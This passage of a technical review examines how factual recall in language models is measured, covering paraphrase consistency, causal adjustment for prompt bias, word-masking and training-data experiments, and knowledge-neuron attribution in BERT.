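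| Model | Correct with LAMA's template (%) | Consistency (%) | Correct with every template (%) | Correct with at least one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest object | 23.1 | 100.0 | 23.1 | 23.2 |
| BERT-large | 48.1 | 61.1 | 29.5 | 65.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2 | 56.3 | 22.5 | 60.1 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge (another masked model) | 41.7 | 52.1 | 23.8 | 58.8 |

BERT-large gives two paraphrases the same answer about 61% of the time, ranging from 44% for questions about owners to 92% for questions about capitals. Even when two templates share their vocabulary and grammatical structure and differ only in things like tense or word order, it gives the same answer only 78.7% of the time.

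It is unclear which column measures what BERT-large knows. Elazar and colleagues treat the 65.7% as the share of facts for which the model has the required knowledge, and conclude that it hasn't stored many of the rest. But each extra template gives the model another chance to guess the right answer, especially when the list of candidates is short. The 29.5% errs on the low side, since a single awkward template disqualifies a fact. BERT-large was more consistent on facts that it got right at least once (65.2%) than on facts that it never got right (48.1%). Recalling some of the facts it got right would explain this difference, but so would consistently guessing a common answer.

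Elazar and colleagues also looked at the last-layer vectors that the models compute at the gap. These vectors clustered mostly by template and much less by subject. For all but one of the models, however, the strength of the clustering barely correlated with consistency. A template can evidently account for much of the vector without determining the answer.

### A causal graph of the evaluation

If scores depend on wording, the conclusion that one model knows more than another may depend on it too. Some of the researchers who built WIKI-UNI studied this problem a year later in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2022). They drew the whole testing procedure as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Its nodes include the training text, the model, the template, the test facts and the final score.

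Cao and colleagues want to measure the effect of the model $M$ on the score $E$ through the predictor $I$, which is formed by combining the model with a template. They found three backdoor paths that also connect $M$ and $E$. A *backdoor path* is a non-causal route between the supposed cause and the outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the cause. It usually runs through a *confounder*, a common cause of two variables that makes them vary together even if neither affects the other.

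| Their name for the bias | Backdoor path | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt preference | $M \leftarrow C \leftarrow L \rightarrow P \rightarrow I \rightarrow E$ | People's habits of expression ($L$) shape both the training text ($C$) and the template ($P$) |
| Instance verbalization | $M \leftarrow C \leftarrow L \rightarrow X \rightarrow E$ | The same habits shape the names in the test prompts ($X$) |
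| Sample disparity | $M \leftarrow C \leftarrow D_a \rightarrow D_b \rightarrow T \rightarrow X \rightarrow E$ | The source of the training text ($D_a$) influences the pool of facts ($D_b$) that supplies the test ($T$) |

The arrow between $D_a$ and $D_b$ can also point the other way. Wikipedia is the usual example of the overlap, since it is in BERT's training text but not GPT-2's, and LAMA's facts are closely tied to it.

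To measure prompt preference, Cao and colleagues kept the 32 LAMA relations with a single correct answer and collected at least five equivalent templates for each. They fixed the templates before running any experiments. They also put the gap at the end of each template so that GPT-2 could use them too. BART, the fourth model, reads in both directions but writes from left to right.

| Model | P@1, worst templates | LAMA's templates | Best templates | Standard deviation |
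|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 23.45 | 39.08 | 46.73 | 8.75 |
| RoBERTa-large | 15.64 | 32.27 | 41.35 | 9.07 |
| BART-large | 16.21 | 27.68 | 38.93 | 8.35 |
| GPT-2 XL | 11.19 | 24.19 | 33.52 | 8.56 |

The ranking of the models changed with the template on 31 of the 32 relations. Across four templates for "owned by", three different models ranked first and three different models ranked last. On "languages spoken", BERT-large scored from 3.90% to 65.44% depending on the template, and BART-large scored from 0.22% to 71.94%.

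The best and worst columns are extremes, because they take the highest and lowest score separately for each relation. Averaged over relations, BERT-large still comes first and GPT-2 XL last with all three sets of templates, so a comparison over many relations is more reliable than the results for "owned by" suggest. Some of the very low scores probably come from templates that don't make clear what type of answer is wanted, such as "used to work in". The models seem to have been free to answer with any word, since BERT-large gave "town" as the birthplace of Sir Isaac Newton. Unclear templates can't be the whole explanation, because in ParaRel the candidates are all of the right type and BERT-large still gives different answers for 39% of pairs.

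**Names.** BERT-large names Washington as the capital of "the U.S." but Chicago as the capital of "America". It gives Berlin as the birthplace of "Einstein" but Vienna for "Albert Einstein" (he was born in Ulm). Cao and colleagues took up to five names for each subject from Wikidata and measured how often the prediction stayed the same when the name changed. The average was below 40% for all four models. Some of this instability is reasonable, since "America" can mean a continent and many people share the surname "Einstein". A different name may also give the model a different cue to the answer. The figure therefore includes both failures to connect two names for the same thing and sensible responses to a vaguer question.

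Cao and colleagues tested the effect of overlap in training text by further training BERT and GPT-2 on 99,000 sentences, a mix of Wikipedia sentences supplied with LAMA and web text similar to GPT-2's original training data. Both models below have 24 layers.

| Further training | BERT-large, P@1 | GPT-2 medium, P@1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.08 | 22.60 | 16.48 |
| Web text only | 33.08 | 22.11 | 10.97 |
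| 40% LAMA sentences | 39.75 | 30.29 | 9.46 |
| LAMA sentences only | 42.51 | 33.12 | 9.39 |

Both models scored higher with more LAMA-related text, and the gap between them shrank by about seven points. Cao and colleagues take this as strong confirmation that differences in training text bias the comparison. However, the second row shows that more than three quarters of the narrowing occurs without any LAMA sentences. Further training on web text lowered BERT's score by six points and GPT-2's by half a point. Adding the LAMA sentences then raised the scores by similar amounts, 9.4 points for BERT and 11.0 for GPT-2.

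It is also debatable whether an advantage from training text is a bias. A model trained on more of Wikipedia may simply recall more of its facts. That advantage is relevant when choosing a finished model, but it confounds a comparison of BERT's design with GPT-2's. Cao and colleagues make the same point in their conclusion, urging evaluators to decide whether they are assessing the architecture, the training text or both.

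### Backdoor adjustment

If a set of variables $Z$ blocks every backdoor path between a cause $X$ and an outcome $Y$, and contains nothing that $X$ affects, the causal effect follows from ordinary observations:

$$P(Y=y\mid do(X=x))=\sum_z P(Y=y\mid X=x,Z=z)\,P(Z=z).$$

$do(X=x)$ means setting $X$ to $x$ rather than observing that it has this value. The formula, called *backdoor adjustment*, compares cases within each group $z$, then averages the results across groups with weights that don't depend on $x$.

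No one can observe $L$, $D_a$ or $D_b$ directly. But every backdoor path in the graph of Cao and colleagues passes through the template $P$ or the named test facts $X$, so they adjust for those two:

$$P(E\mid do(M=m),R=r)=\sum_{p}\sum_{x}P(p,x)\,P(E\mid m,r,p,x).$$

Here $R$ is the relation. The exact sum would need every valid template and every way of naming the test facts, along with the probability of each. Cao and colleagues approximate it by sampling $K_p$ templates for each relation and $K_x$ names for each fact, and they assume that all are equally likely. In practice, this means averaging a model's scores:

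$$\text{score}(m,r)\approx\frac{1}{K_pK_x}\sum_{i=1}^{K_p}\sum_{j=1}^{K_x}\text{P@1}(m,r,p_i,x_j),$$

where $x_j$ stands for the test facts with the $j$-th choice of names.

To see whether this makes comparisons more reliable, they ranked eight models on 1,000 random subsets of LAMA, each with 20 relations. A model's *rank consistency* is the percentage of runs in which it takes its most common rank. The overall figure is the percentage of runs in which all eight models are in the most common order.

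| | One random choice each run | LAMA's templates and names | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 78.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| BART-large | 61.3 | 97.7 | 100.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 40.7 | 63.5 | 98.2 |
| BART-base | 61.6 | 63.4 | 98.2 |
| BERT-base | 45.4 | 56.4 | 86.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 42.2 | 56.1 | 86.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 44.0 | 75.7 | 77.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 35.7 | 74.2 | 77.8 |
| All eight in order | 5.5 | 25.5 | 68.5 |

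After adjustment, the remaining instability seems to come mostly from models with neighbouring ranks swapping places. BERT-base and RoBERTa-large have identical figures, as do RoBERTa-base and GPT-2 XL, and GPT-2 medium and BART-base. This would happen if the models in each pair swapped ranks only with each other.

### What the adjustment leaves in place

Averaging over templates would produce a rise like the one from 5.5% to 68.5% whether or not the causal graph is right. BERT-large's scores have a standard deviation of about 8.75 points across templates. If a researcher draws one template at random for each of 20 relations, the average will typically be off by about 2 points ($8.75/\sqrt{20}$). With five independent draws per relation, the error falls to about 0.9 points, and models with similar scores change rank less often. The rise from 25.5% is more informative, because LAMA's own templates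 stay the same from run to run and only the relations vary. It suggests that using one template per relation makes the gap between two models depend heavily on which relations are in the test.

A model can answer paraphrased questions consistently and still be wrong. In ParaRel, always naming the most common object is perfectly consistent but only 23.1% accurate. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base to give matching predictions for paraphrases of three relations, then tested it on 25 others. When they combined this with BERT's usual training task, consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0% and accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%. Without the usual task, consistency reached 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%, below the 24.4% from always naming the most common object. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that some newer models also answer paraphrased questions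 very consistently, but often with low accuracy.

Averaging over templates adjusts for prompt preference, but it can also fail to remove prompt bias. If one birthplace template biases the model toward London and another toward Rome, averaging reduces the influence of each, but if all the templates bias it toward London, the average will be biased the same way.

Weighting the wordings equally is another assumption, and it can change which model scores higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A scores 60% with a common wording and 20% with a rare one, while model B scores 30% and 40%. With equal weights, A leads by 40% to 35%. If the second wording gets four fifths of the weight, B leads by 38% to 28%. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their result holds only under an assumed distribution. The causal graph does not determine how to combine the scores. *State of What Art?* (2024),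 a paper on evaluation with many prompts, bases that choice on the purpose: an average over a large collection of prompts for a developer interested in robustness, and each model's best prompt for someone building an application.

A more basic problem with calling the template a confounder is that an ordinary LAMA comparison gives every model the same template and the same facts, which already blocks the backdoor paths. The remaining effect is an interaction, in which a given template suits one model better than another. Averaging over templates answers a broader and usually more useful question than testing with one template, but it doesn't remove a spurious association, because the single-template test didn't contain one.

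Sampling new names and templates does not remove BERT's training-data advantage, because LAMA's facts stay the same and BERT has read more about them than GPT-2 has. Weakening the advantage would require drawing facts from a pool that none of the models' training texts favoured, or giving the models similar training. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) studies a related problem, in which developers use knowledge of the evaluation tasks when they train a model. One remedy is to train all the models on the same task data before testing them, which *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) recommends as a default.

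That remedy depends on having suitable training data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gives the example of MMLU, a broad knowledge test whose training questions concentrate on reading comprehension. For factual recall, brief training could make all models equally familiar with the form of the question without giving them the same facts, but it could also teach them which answers are common, as happened with fitted templates.

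Cao and colleagues' graph represents the whole model as a single node, so the adjustment can correct an evaluation but can't locate a mediator inside the model. Causal tracing is applied inside the model, but paraphrasing the prompt can change which layers it identifies.

### What a failed question shows about stored facts

Newer models are still sensitive to wording, though most of this doesn't show in their average scores. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 GPT, Llama and Qwen models on paraphrased questions. They used automatic checks to discard paraphrases that changed the meaning, and turned off random sampling so that only the wording could alter an answer. GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and averaged 37.4% across wordings. Its grade changed with the wording on 29.7% of the questions, but gains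 on some questions largely cancelled losses on others.

Each answer was graded "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", so the grade can change even when neither answer is correct. For Qwen3 1.7B, the grade on the original SimpleQA question differed from the majority grade in 21.8% of cases. The model was right only about 1% of the time, so nearly all of these differences must have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

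Faghih and colleagues take a correct answer to at least one wording as a sign that the model has the knowledge but fails to retrieve it reliably. To improve retrieval, they had models paraphrase a question before answering. Six of seven models gave more correct answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, went from 9.2% to 12.3% correct, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Much of the improvement may come from models guessing more often.

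In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) more directly separated facts a model lacks from facts it has stored but fails to recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. One fact was that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another group. To test whether a model had *encoded* this fact, they showed it the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and asked it to continue. In a second version, a question replaced the unfinished sentence. The model generated eight answers to each version, and the fact counted as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers to either version were correct.

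To count as *known*, a fact has to pass the same threshold on four questions asked without the article. Two ask for the bassist and two for the band, and each pair has one question worded closely to the article and one worded conversationally. The researchers ran these questions with and without "thinking", in which a model writes intermediate text before it answers. They never allowed thinking in the encoding test, because a model might work out a fact it hadn't stored.

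The 13 models tested come from the Gemini, GPT and Gemma families. The table gives percentages of all facts, except in the last column. That column is calculated from the others and from the small share of facts that models had not encoded and got right only by thinking.

| Model | Encoded | Encoded and known without thinking | Encoded and known only with thinking | Encoded but not known | Share of failures without thinking in which the fact was encoded |
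|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 63 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 14 |

When a large model fails a question about a Wikipedia fact, that is poor evidence that it hasn't encoded the fact. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages, compared with 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. But without thinking it recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they had failed to recall without it, but at most a fifth of the facts they hadn't encoded.

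The definitions account for part of the gap between encoding and knowing. A fact needs one success out of two to count as encoded, but four out of four to count as known. The encoding test also requires only the object of the fact, while two of the knowledge questions are reversed and require the subject. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on the forward questions alone, and about 65% when the reverse questions were included. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were generally no harder than forward ones, so the models could often recognise an answer they failed to produce.

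Calderon and colleagues also report that "phrasing is not a factor", which seems to contradict both ParaRel and Faghih and colleagues. None of their 104 statistical tests comparing success with the two kinds of wording showed a significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. But these tests compare overall success rates, which stay the same if a model gains as many facts as it loses when the wording changes, as happened with GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA. Both kinds of wording are also complete questions, whereas a LAMA template is a fragment that may not make clear what kind of answer it needs.

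BERT missed a third of ParaRel's facts with every template, and none of this shows that it had stored them. Gemma 3 1B, which is larger than BERT-large, hadn't encoded the fact in 86% of its failures. For models of that size, missing knowledge is still the more likely explanation when every wording fails. When only some wordings fail, as with Adriaan Pauw, the model could have recalled the correct answer or guessed it, and rewording the question can't show which.

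## Which words and which training statistics drive the answer

Rewording a question changes many words at once and doesn't show where the model learned the association behind its answer. Two studies looked for more specific causes outside the network. In *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?* (2022), Li, Li and colleagues masked a few words at a time in Wikipedia sentences. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022), Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, who include most of the team behind ParaRel, estimated how word counts in the training text affect a model's answers.

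### Masking words in a sentence

One of the sentences in the masking study gives Columbus's dates of birth and death and calls him an Italian explorer. With the date of death hidden, a model has to restore it from the rest. Li and colleagues sorted the remaining words by three kinds of association with the missing ones:

- *Knowledge-dependent* words name the subject and relation of the fact, here "Columbus" and "died". Together they must determine a single object in Wikidata.
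- *Positionally close* words are the ones nearest the gap, here "died" and "was".
- *Highly co-occurring* words appear with the object more often in Wikipedia than their overall frequency would suggest, here "Columbus" and "explorer". The score for a word $w$ and object $o$ is $P(w\mid o)/P(w)$.

To measure the effect of a group, they first hid only the object and noted the rank of the correct answer among the model's predictions. They converted the rank to a score $r$, equal to 1/rank, or 0 if the answer fell outside the top 100. Then they masked the group as well, calculated the score again and averaged the difference over $N$ sentences:

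$$\text{effect}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\left[r_s(\text{group visible})-r_s(\text{group masked})\right].$$

This is a total effect. Within a sentence, every group had the same number of words, about four on average in a sentence of 23. A fourth group of randomly chosen words served as a control. The data were 4.8 million Wikipedia sentences that T-REx matches to facts. The models were versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and SpanBERT, a BERT variant that learns by restoring runs of hidden words. The table gives the percentage of objects each model restored correctly.

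| Model | Only the object hidden | Knowledge-dependent words also masked | Close words also masked | Co-occurring words also masked | Random words also masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 36.9 | 22.1 | 2.7 | 19.0 | 27.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 42.8 | 28.3 | 9.0 | 21.2 | 32.7 |
| SpanBERT-large | 52.2 | 36.9 | 16.7 | 26.8 | 39.9 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 47.6 | 23.0 | 11.6 | 15.3 | 24.4 |

Close words had the largest effect in every model. In BERT-large, the effects on the reciprocal-rank scale were 0.41 for close words, 0.18 for co-occurring words, 0.16 for knowledge-dependent words and 0.10 for random words. The co-occurring and knowledge-dependent groups differ little in BERT, and they share 44% of their words because a subject's name often co-occurs with the object.

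Li and colleagues then tested whether a model's dependence on each group of words correlates with how well it answers. They took the facts whose object the model had restored correctly in the Wikipedia sentence, queried them with ParaRel's templates, and scored each fact by its average reciprocal rank multiplied by the consistency of the answers. In all 17 models, facts with a larger effect from knowledge-dependent words tended to score higher, with correlations from 0.05 to 0.30. The correlation was always negative for close words, from −0.04 to −0.22, and ranged from about zero to 0.16 for co-occurring words.

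They conclude that models rely most on the least effective clues. But the correlations are weak, and even one of 0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the variation between facts. No one intervened on the dependence itself, so the negative correlation doesn't show that relying on close words does harm. Some sentences also make the missing word easy to guess. In a sentence about Drayton, an English hamlet near Daventry, masking the close words lowered SpanBERT's score by 0.95, while masking the knowledge-dependent words had no effect. The model then failed all three short prompts about Drayton's location, perhaps because it had never stored the fact and had restored the word from the surrounding description. In a sentence that mentions Kinshasa as the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, only the knowledge-dependent words mattered (0.86), and the model got all three short prompts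 right.

### Does a mask remove only one word's information?

The method assumes that masking a word removes only what that word contributes, but the random control gives reason to doubt this. In ALBERT-xxlarge, masking random words lowers accuracy by 23.2 points, and masking knowledge-dependent words lowers it by 24.6. In the smaller ALBERT-xlarge, masking random words lowers accuracy slightly more than masking knowledge-dependent words (25.8 points against 24.7). For these models, most of the apparent dependence on knowledge-dependent words could be damage from the extra masks. The control is also imperfect, because a random selection sometimes includes the subject.

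Hiding the object and four other words removes about a quarter of the sentence, whereas BERT's training hides about 15% of the tokens. Masking the closest words also joins several gaps into one long gap, so the input no longer shows where the object starts and ends. The model could predict the right words one position too early and be marked wrong. SpanBERT, which was trained on long gaps, keeps 32% of its accuracy when the closest words are masked, while BERT-large keeps 7%. One would expect this difference if part of the close-word effect came from the unfamiliar gap, though the two models also differ in other ways. The control masks random words, which are rarely next to the object, so it doesn't correct for the long gap. Replacing the closest words with others that fit the grammar would be a better test.

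Masking also tests whether words are necessary for the answer. If the rest of the sentence is enough to identify the answer, masking "Columbus" and "died" can have little effect even when the model has stored the fact well.

### Estimating the effect of training statistics

Even a perfect masking experiment would not explain why the model associates two words. Elazar and colleagues tested three statistics of the training text that might explain it. An *exact match* means that the text contains the completed prompt word for word. *Template–object co-occurrence* identifies the object that appears most often with a template, regardless of the subject, so it could be a source of prompt bias. *Subject–object co-occurrence* identifies the object that shares the most sentences with the subject, regardless of what those sentences are about.

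Changing the counts and retraining the model would test this directly, but retraining is expensive, so the researchers drew a causal graph and estimated the effects from existing models. In the graph, facts about the world influence how often a subject and object appear together. Facts, templates and these counts produce the training text, which produces the model. The fact and template also produce the test prompt, which combines with the model to give the prediction. The template also influences how often each object appears with it.

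The graph determines which confounders to adjust for. For exact matches, they are the template, the fact and the subject–object count. For template–object co-occurrence, it is whether the completed sentence appears in the training text. For subject–object co-occurrence, it is the count itself, grouped into five bands (0–1, 2–10, 11–100, 101–1,000 and above). The estimator is the backdoor adjustment used for comparing models across templates. For subject–object co-occurrence, let $S=1$ if object $o$ is the subject's most frequent companion and $S=0$ if it isn't, let $C$ be the band, and let $\hat y$ be the model's answer:

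$$\text{effect}=\sum_c\left[P(\hat y=o\mid S=1,C=c)-P(\hat y=o\mid S=0,C=c)\right]P(C=c).$$

To make the comparison fair, "Tracing Prompt Bias in the Factual Recall of Language Models by Causal Intervention" matches each most frequent object with the runner-up for the same subject and template. It also presents 194 "anti-patterns", templates that call for the same type of answer but express a different relation. For example, "[X] was sold to [Y]" is an anti-pattern for the relation between a product and its developer. If a model still outputs the developer, its answer probably doesn't depend on the template.

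### One fact through both methods

The fact (Safari, developed by, Apple) can illustrate both procedures. The example for the masking method is the made-up sentence "Safari, a web browser developed by Apple, runs on Macs", with "Apple" hidden. The ranks below are also invented.

| Other words masked | Rank of "Apple" | Reciprocal rank | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1.00 | |
| Safari, developed (knowledge-dependent) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
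| by, runs (close) | 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Safari, Macs (co-occurring) | 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

This example of estimating the effect of training statistics uses real counts and model answers from Elazar and colleagues. Safari appears with Apple in 269 sentences and with Google in 256. Apple is therefore the most frequent object, and it is matched with Google, the runner-up, whose count is also in the 101–1,000 band. The model completes "Safari is a product of" with Apple, which scores 1 for the most frequent object and 0 for the runner-up, a difference of 1. It completes the anti-pattern "Safari was sold to" with Boeing, which scores 0 for both, a difference of 0. If these were the only two prompts, the estimated effect would be the average difference, 0.5, or 50 percentage points.

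The masking method measures how much the answer depends on particular words in one sentence, while the other method measures how often answers agree with a ranking of counts. In this illustration, all 50 points come from a correct answer that the model may have recalled.

### Effect sizes and missing confounders

Elazar and colleagues applied the method to 32 masked models: two released BERTs, 25 retrainings of BERT-base with different random seeds, four ALBERTs, and a RoBERTa-base that they trained themselves because the original's training text isn't public. The effects are in percentage points.

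| Model | Exact match | Template–object | Subject–object |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| 25 BERT-base retrainings, average | 3.73 | 9.12 | 17.83 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 4.89 | 6.47 | 16.52 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |

The order of the two co-occurrence effects is reversed in RoBERTa, so the ranking doesn't hold for masked models in general. In models with random weights, the subject–object effects were within half a point of zero, which suggests that training produces the subject–object effect.

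The effects behind these averages also differ greatly between relations. Across the 25 retrainings, the subject–object effect was 57.7 points for manufacturers and 57.6 for capitals, but only 1.9 for birthplaces. The template–object effect was about 50 points for music genres and 0.4 for capitals. A general finding about co-occurrence is therefore weak evidence about what drives a model's answer on Dante's birthplace.

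Elazar and colleagues interpret the 18.54 for BERT-base as the share of its predictions based on the object that appears most often with the subject in the training data. The estimate does not support a claim that strong. They acknowledge that the method assumes no unobserved confounders, an assumption that cannot be tested with these data, and they leave a sensitivity analysis to later work.

The graph omits at least one plausible confounder, the form of the subject's name. Most of the products in LAMA's manufacturer facts have the manufacturer in their name, which raises the co-occurrence count and also gives the model a cue. This makes the largest effect in the study one of the hardest to interpret.

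Another problem is that two words often appear together *because* the text states the fact. A model that learned from those statements that Apple develops Safari would also give the most frequent object. Adjusting for the number of shared sentences doesn't separate sentences that state the fact from those that only mention both names. The anti-patterns help, but the published averages mix them with ordinary templates. As a check, Elazar and colleagues report that a model that always answers correctly would have a subject–object effect of only 0.23. This is hard to reconcile with cases like Safari's, where one correct answer counts fully toward the effect.

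### Changing the training text

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) have since run the kind of experiment that the 2022 study tried to avoid. In *Rewriting History*, they used OLMo 2, a left-to-right model with public training text and saved intermediate versions. For the versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, they selected short stretches of training, replaced documents related to ParaRel facts that the model had originally learned in each stretch, and then repeated the training.

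Replacing every document that contained both a fact's subject and its object lowered accuracy on the targeted facts, but accuracy was still 31 to 67 points higher than always naming the relation's most common object would achieve. Replacing every document that mentioned either one stopped the model from learning those facts at all, but required replacing 17% to 44% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed. Moving documents that contained both names from later in training to earlier helped the model learn more of the facts early.

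Documents that mention a fact's subject and answer together are therefore a cause of factual answers, though not the only one. The runs covered only 150 or 500 training steps, and earlier text may already have taught the model part of a fact. Replacing a document also removes any statement of the fact in it, so the experiment can't distinguish whether the model learned from that statement or from the subject and answer appearing near each other.

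Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, altered a much longer stretch of training. They continued training a small English model (572 million parameters) on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, then tested it on 500 facts in Persian with five possible answers each. The wrong answers were either similar to the correct one, such as other Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace, or drawn at random from the relation.

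| Persian training text | Text removed | Accuracy, similar wrong answers (%) | Accuracy, random wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | none | 46.6 | 61.6 |
| No sentence with both subject and object | 0.6% | 40.0 | 54.2 |
| No sentence with the subject | 8.5% | 32.4 | 42.4 |
| Random sentences removed, none with a test subject or object | 7.8% | 47.2 | 61.4 |
| No Persian training | | 26.0 | 31.4 |

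The random removal shows that losing text in general doesn't explain the drop. Removing sentences with both names lowered the score by 6.6 points, and removing the subject's other sentences lowered it by another 7.6. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model also links names across sentence boundaries. If so, the sentence counts in the 2022 study left out part of the cause. Some of the remaining 32.4% may come from facts learned in English.

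The last column suggests how much guessing from the name can add to accuracy. Accuracy is ten points higher when the wrong answers are random, even if there are no Persian sentences about the subject, probably because a Persian name is enough to favour an Iranian city over Paris.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, controlled a suspected confounder directly. They trained models on invented biographies in which a surname predicted an attribute, such as birth city, with a probability they set. As this probability rose, models got worse at recalling the attributes of people in their training data. Increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not remove the problem. Name cues can therefore interfere with recall as well as replace it when a fact is missing.

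In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on artificial statements, each made of shared tokens, a short distinguishing part, and one of two endings. The shared tokens correspond roughly to a prompt's template. When one ending was more common in training, models tended to give it even when the distinguishing part belonged with the other. The rate of this error, relative to correct recall of the common ending, rose with the logarithm of the ratio of common to rare endings, over ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. This is good evidence that an uneven distribution of answers in training can itself produce something like prompt bias, at least in artificial text.

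Ordinary training text also makes it hard to isolate the effect of repetition, since a sentence may be memorable because it is simple or because it appears often. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned texts, including invented biographies, to appear between 0 and 256 times in the training data of 1B and 8B models. After 16 repetitions, an 8B model could supply a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but accuracy was substantially lower when the prompt gave only the person's name. This supports the main suspicion raised by the masking study, that restoring a fact in familiar text is a poor guide to recalling it from the subject. When the biographies were repeated many times, training on paraphrases instead of exact copies improved the 8B model's recall from the name alone.

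Experiments like these are starting to require less compute. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten in a single training run and found negligible interference between them. In one, an algorithm measured the probability the model assigned to certain invented facts every 1,000 steps and adjusted how often they appeared in the training data. The final model correctly answered 25% of the questions about these facts.

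## Finding neurons that serve the same fact across paraphrases

Changing a model's training text can show where an association comes from, but not which parts of the trained model carry it. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) used ParaRel's paraphrased templates to search BERT-base for individual neurons that make the correct answer more probable however the prompt is worded.

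A neuron here is a single number, called an activation, in the middle of an MLP sublayer. The sublayer compares the incoming vector with 3,072 learned patterns and computes one activation for each. It then multiplies each activation by its own fixed output vector and adds the results to the residual stream. Dai and colleagues compare this to a memory in which the patterns are keys and the output vectors are the stored values. They examined the neurons only at the gap, where BERT predicts the answer. Across 12 layers, there are 36,864 candidates.

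### Scoring a neuron with integrated gradients

To score a neuron, Dai and colleagues set it to zero and raise it in small steps to its usual activation $\bar w$, keeping the prompt the same. At each step they calculate the gradient, which is how fast the probability of the correct answer changes as the activation changes. The score is the average gradient times the usual activation:

$$\text{score}=\bar w\int_0^1\frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha .$$

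$P(\alpha\bar w)$ is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has a fraction $\alpha$ of its usual activation. Dai and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps. The gradient at $\bar w$ alone could be misleading, because the probability may have levelled off at that point even if the neuron raised it a lot.

For one neuron changed on its own, the integral equals $P(\bar w)-P(0)$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Dublin" has a probability of 0.60 when a neuron has its usual activation of 4, and 0.45 when the neuron is at zero. The average gradient is then 0.0375 and the score is 4 × 0.0375 = 0.15, which is the probability lost by switching the neuron off. The score therefore measures how necessary the neuron is for the answer. Because it is computed from a single prompt, without varying the subject or the template, it can't show which of the two the neuron was responding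 to.

### Keeping the neurons that paraphrases share

Some high-scoring neurons may only help BERT recognise that a noun should come next, which also makes "Dublin" more probable. Dai and colleagues assume that neurons like these change with the wording, while those that express the fact stay the same. For each paraphrase, they select the neurons that score more than a fifth of the maximum. They call the neurons selected for more than about 70% of the paraphrases *knowledge neurons*.

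They adjusted the 70% threshold for each relation until the average fact had between two and five neurons. Because they chose this range, the small number of neurons per fact is not evidence that BERT stores facts in so few places.

The data covered 27,738 facts from 34 relations and included 253,448 prompts. For comparison, Dai and colleagues ran the filter on neurons chosen only for their high activation.

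| | Chosen by integrated gradients | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons in common, two facts of the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons in common, two facts of different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the correct answer's probability, neurons set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the correct answer's probability, neurons doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

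The changes are relative, so a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43, and the correct answer could easily remain BERT's first choice. A drop was also to be expected, because the neurons were selected with a score that already measures what happens when a neuron is switched off. The comparison neurons were not selected this way. In *knowledge neurons in pretrained transformers*, a 2021 forum discussion of the paper's first version, a commenter named Paul similarly argues that amplifying any neuron with a large gradient would produce the reported effect, whether or not the neuron retrieves a fact.

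Paul also cites that first version's finding that suppressing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of other correct answers by 0.4% on average, compared with about 40% for the target. He considers even 0.4% rather large for removing about six neurons. The published version reports side effects only for experiments that change the model's weights.

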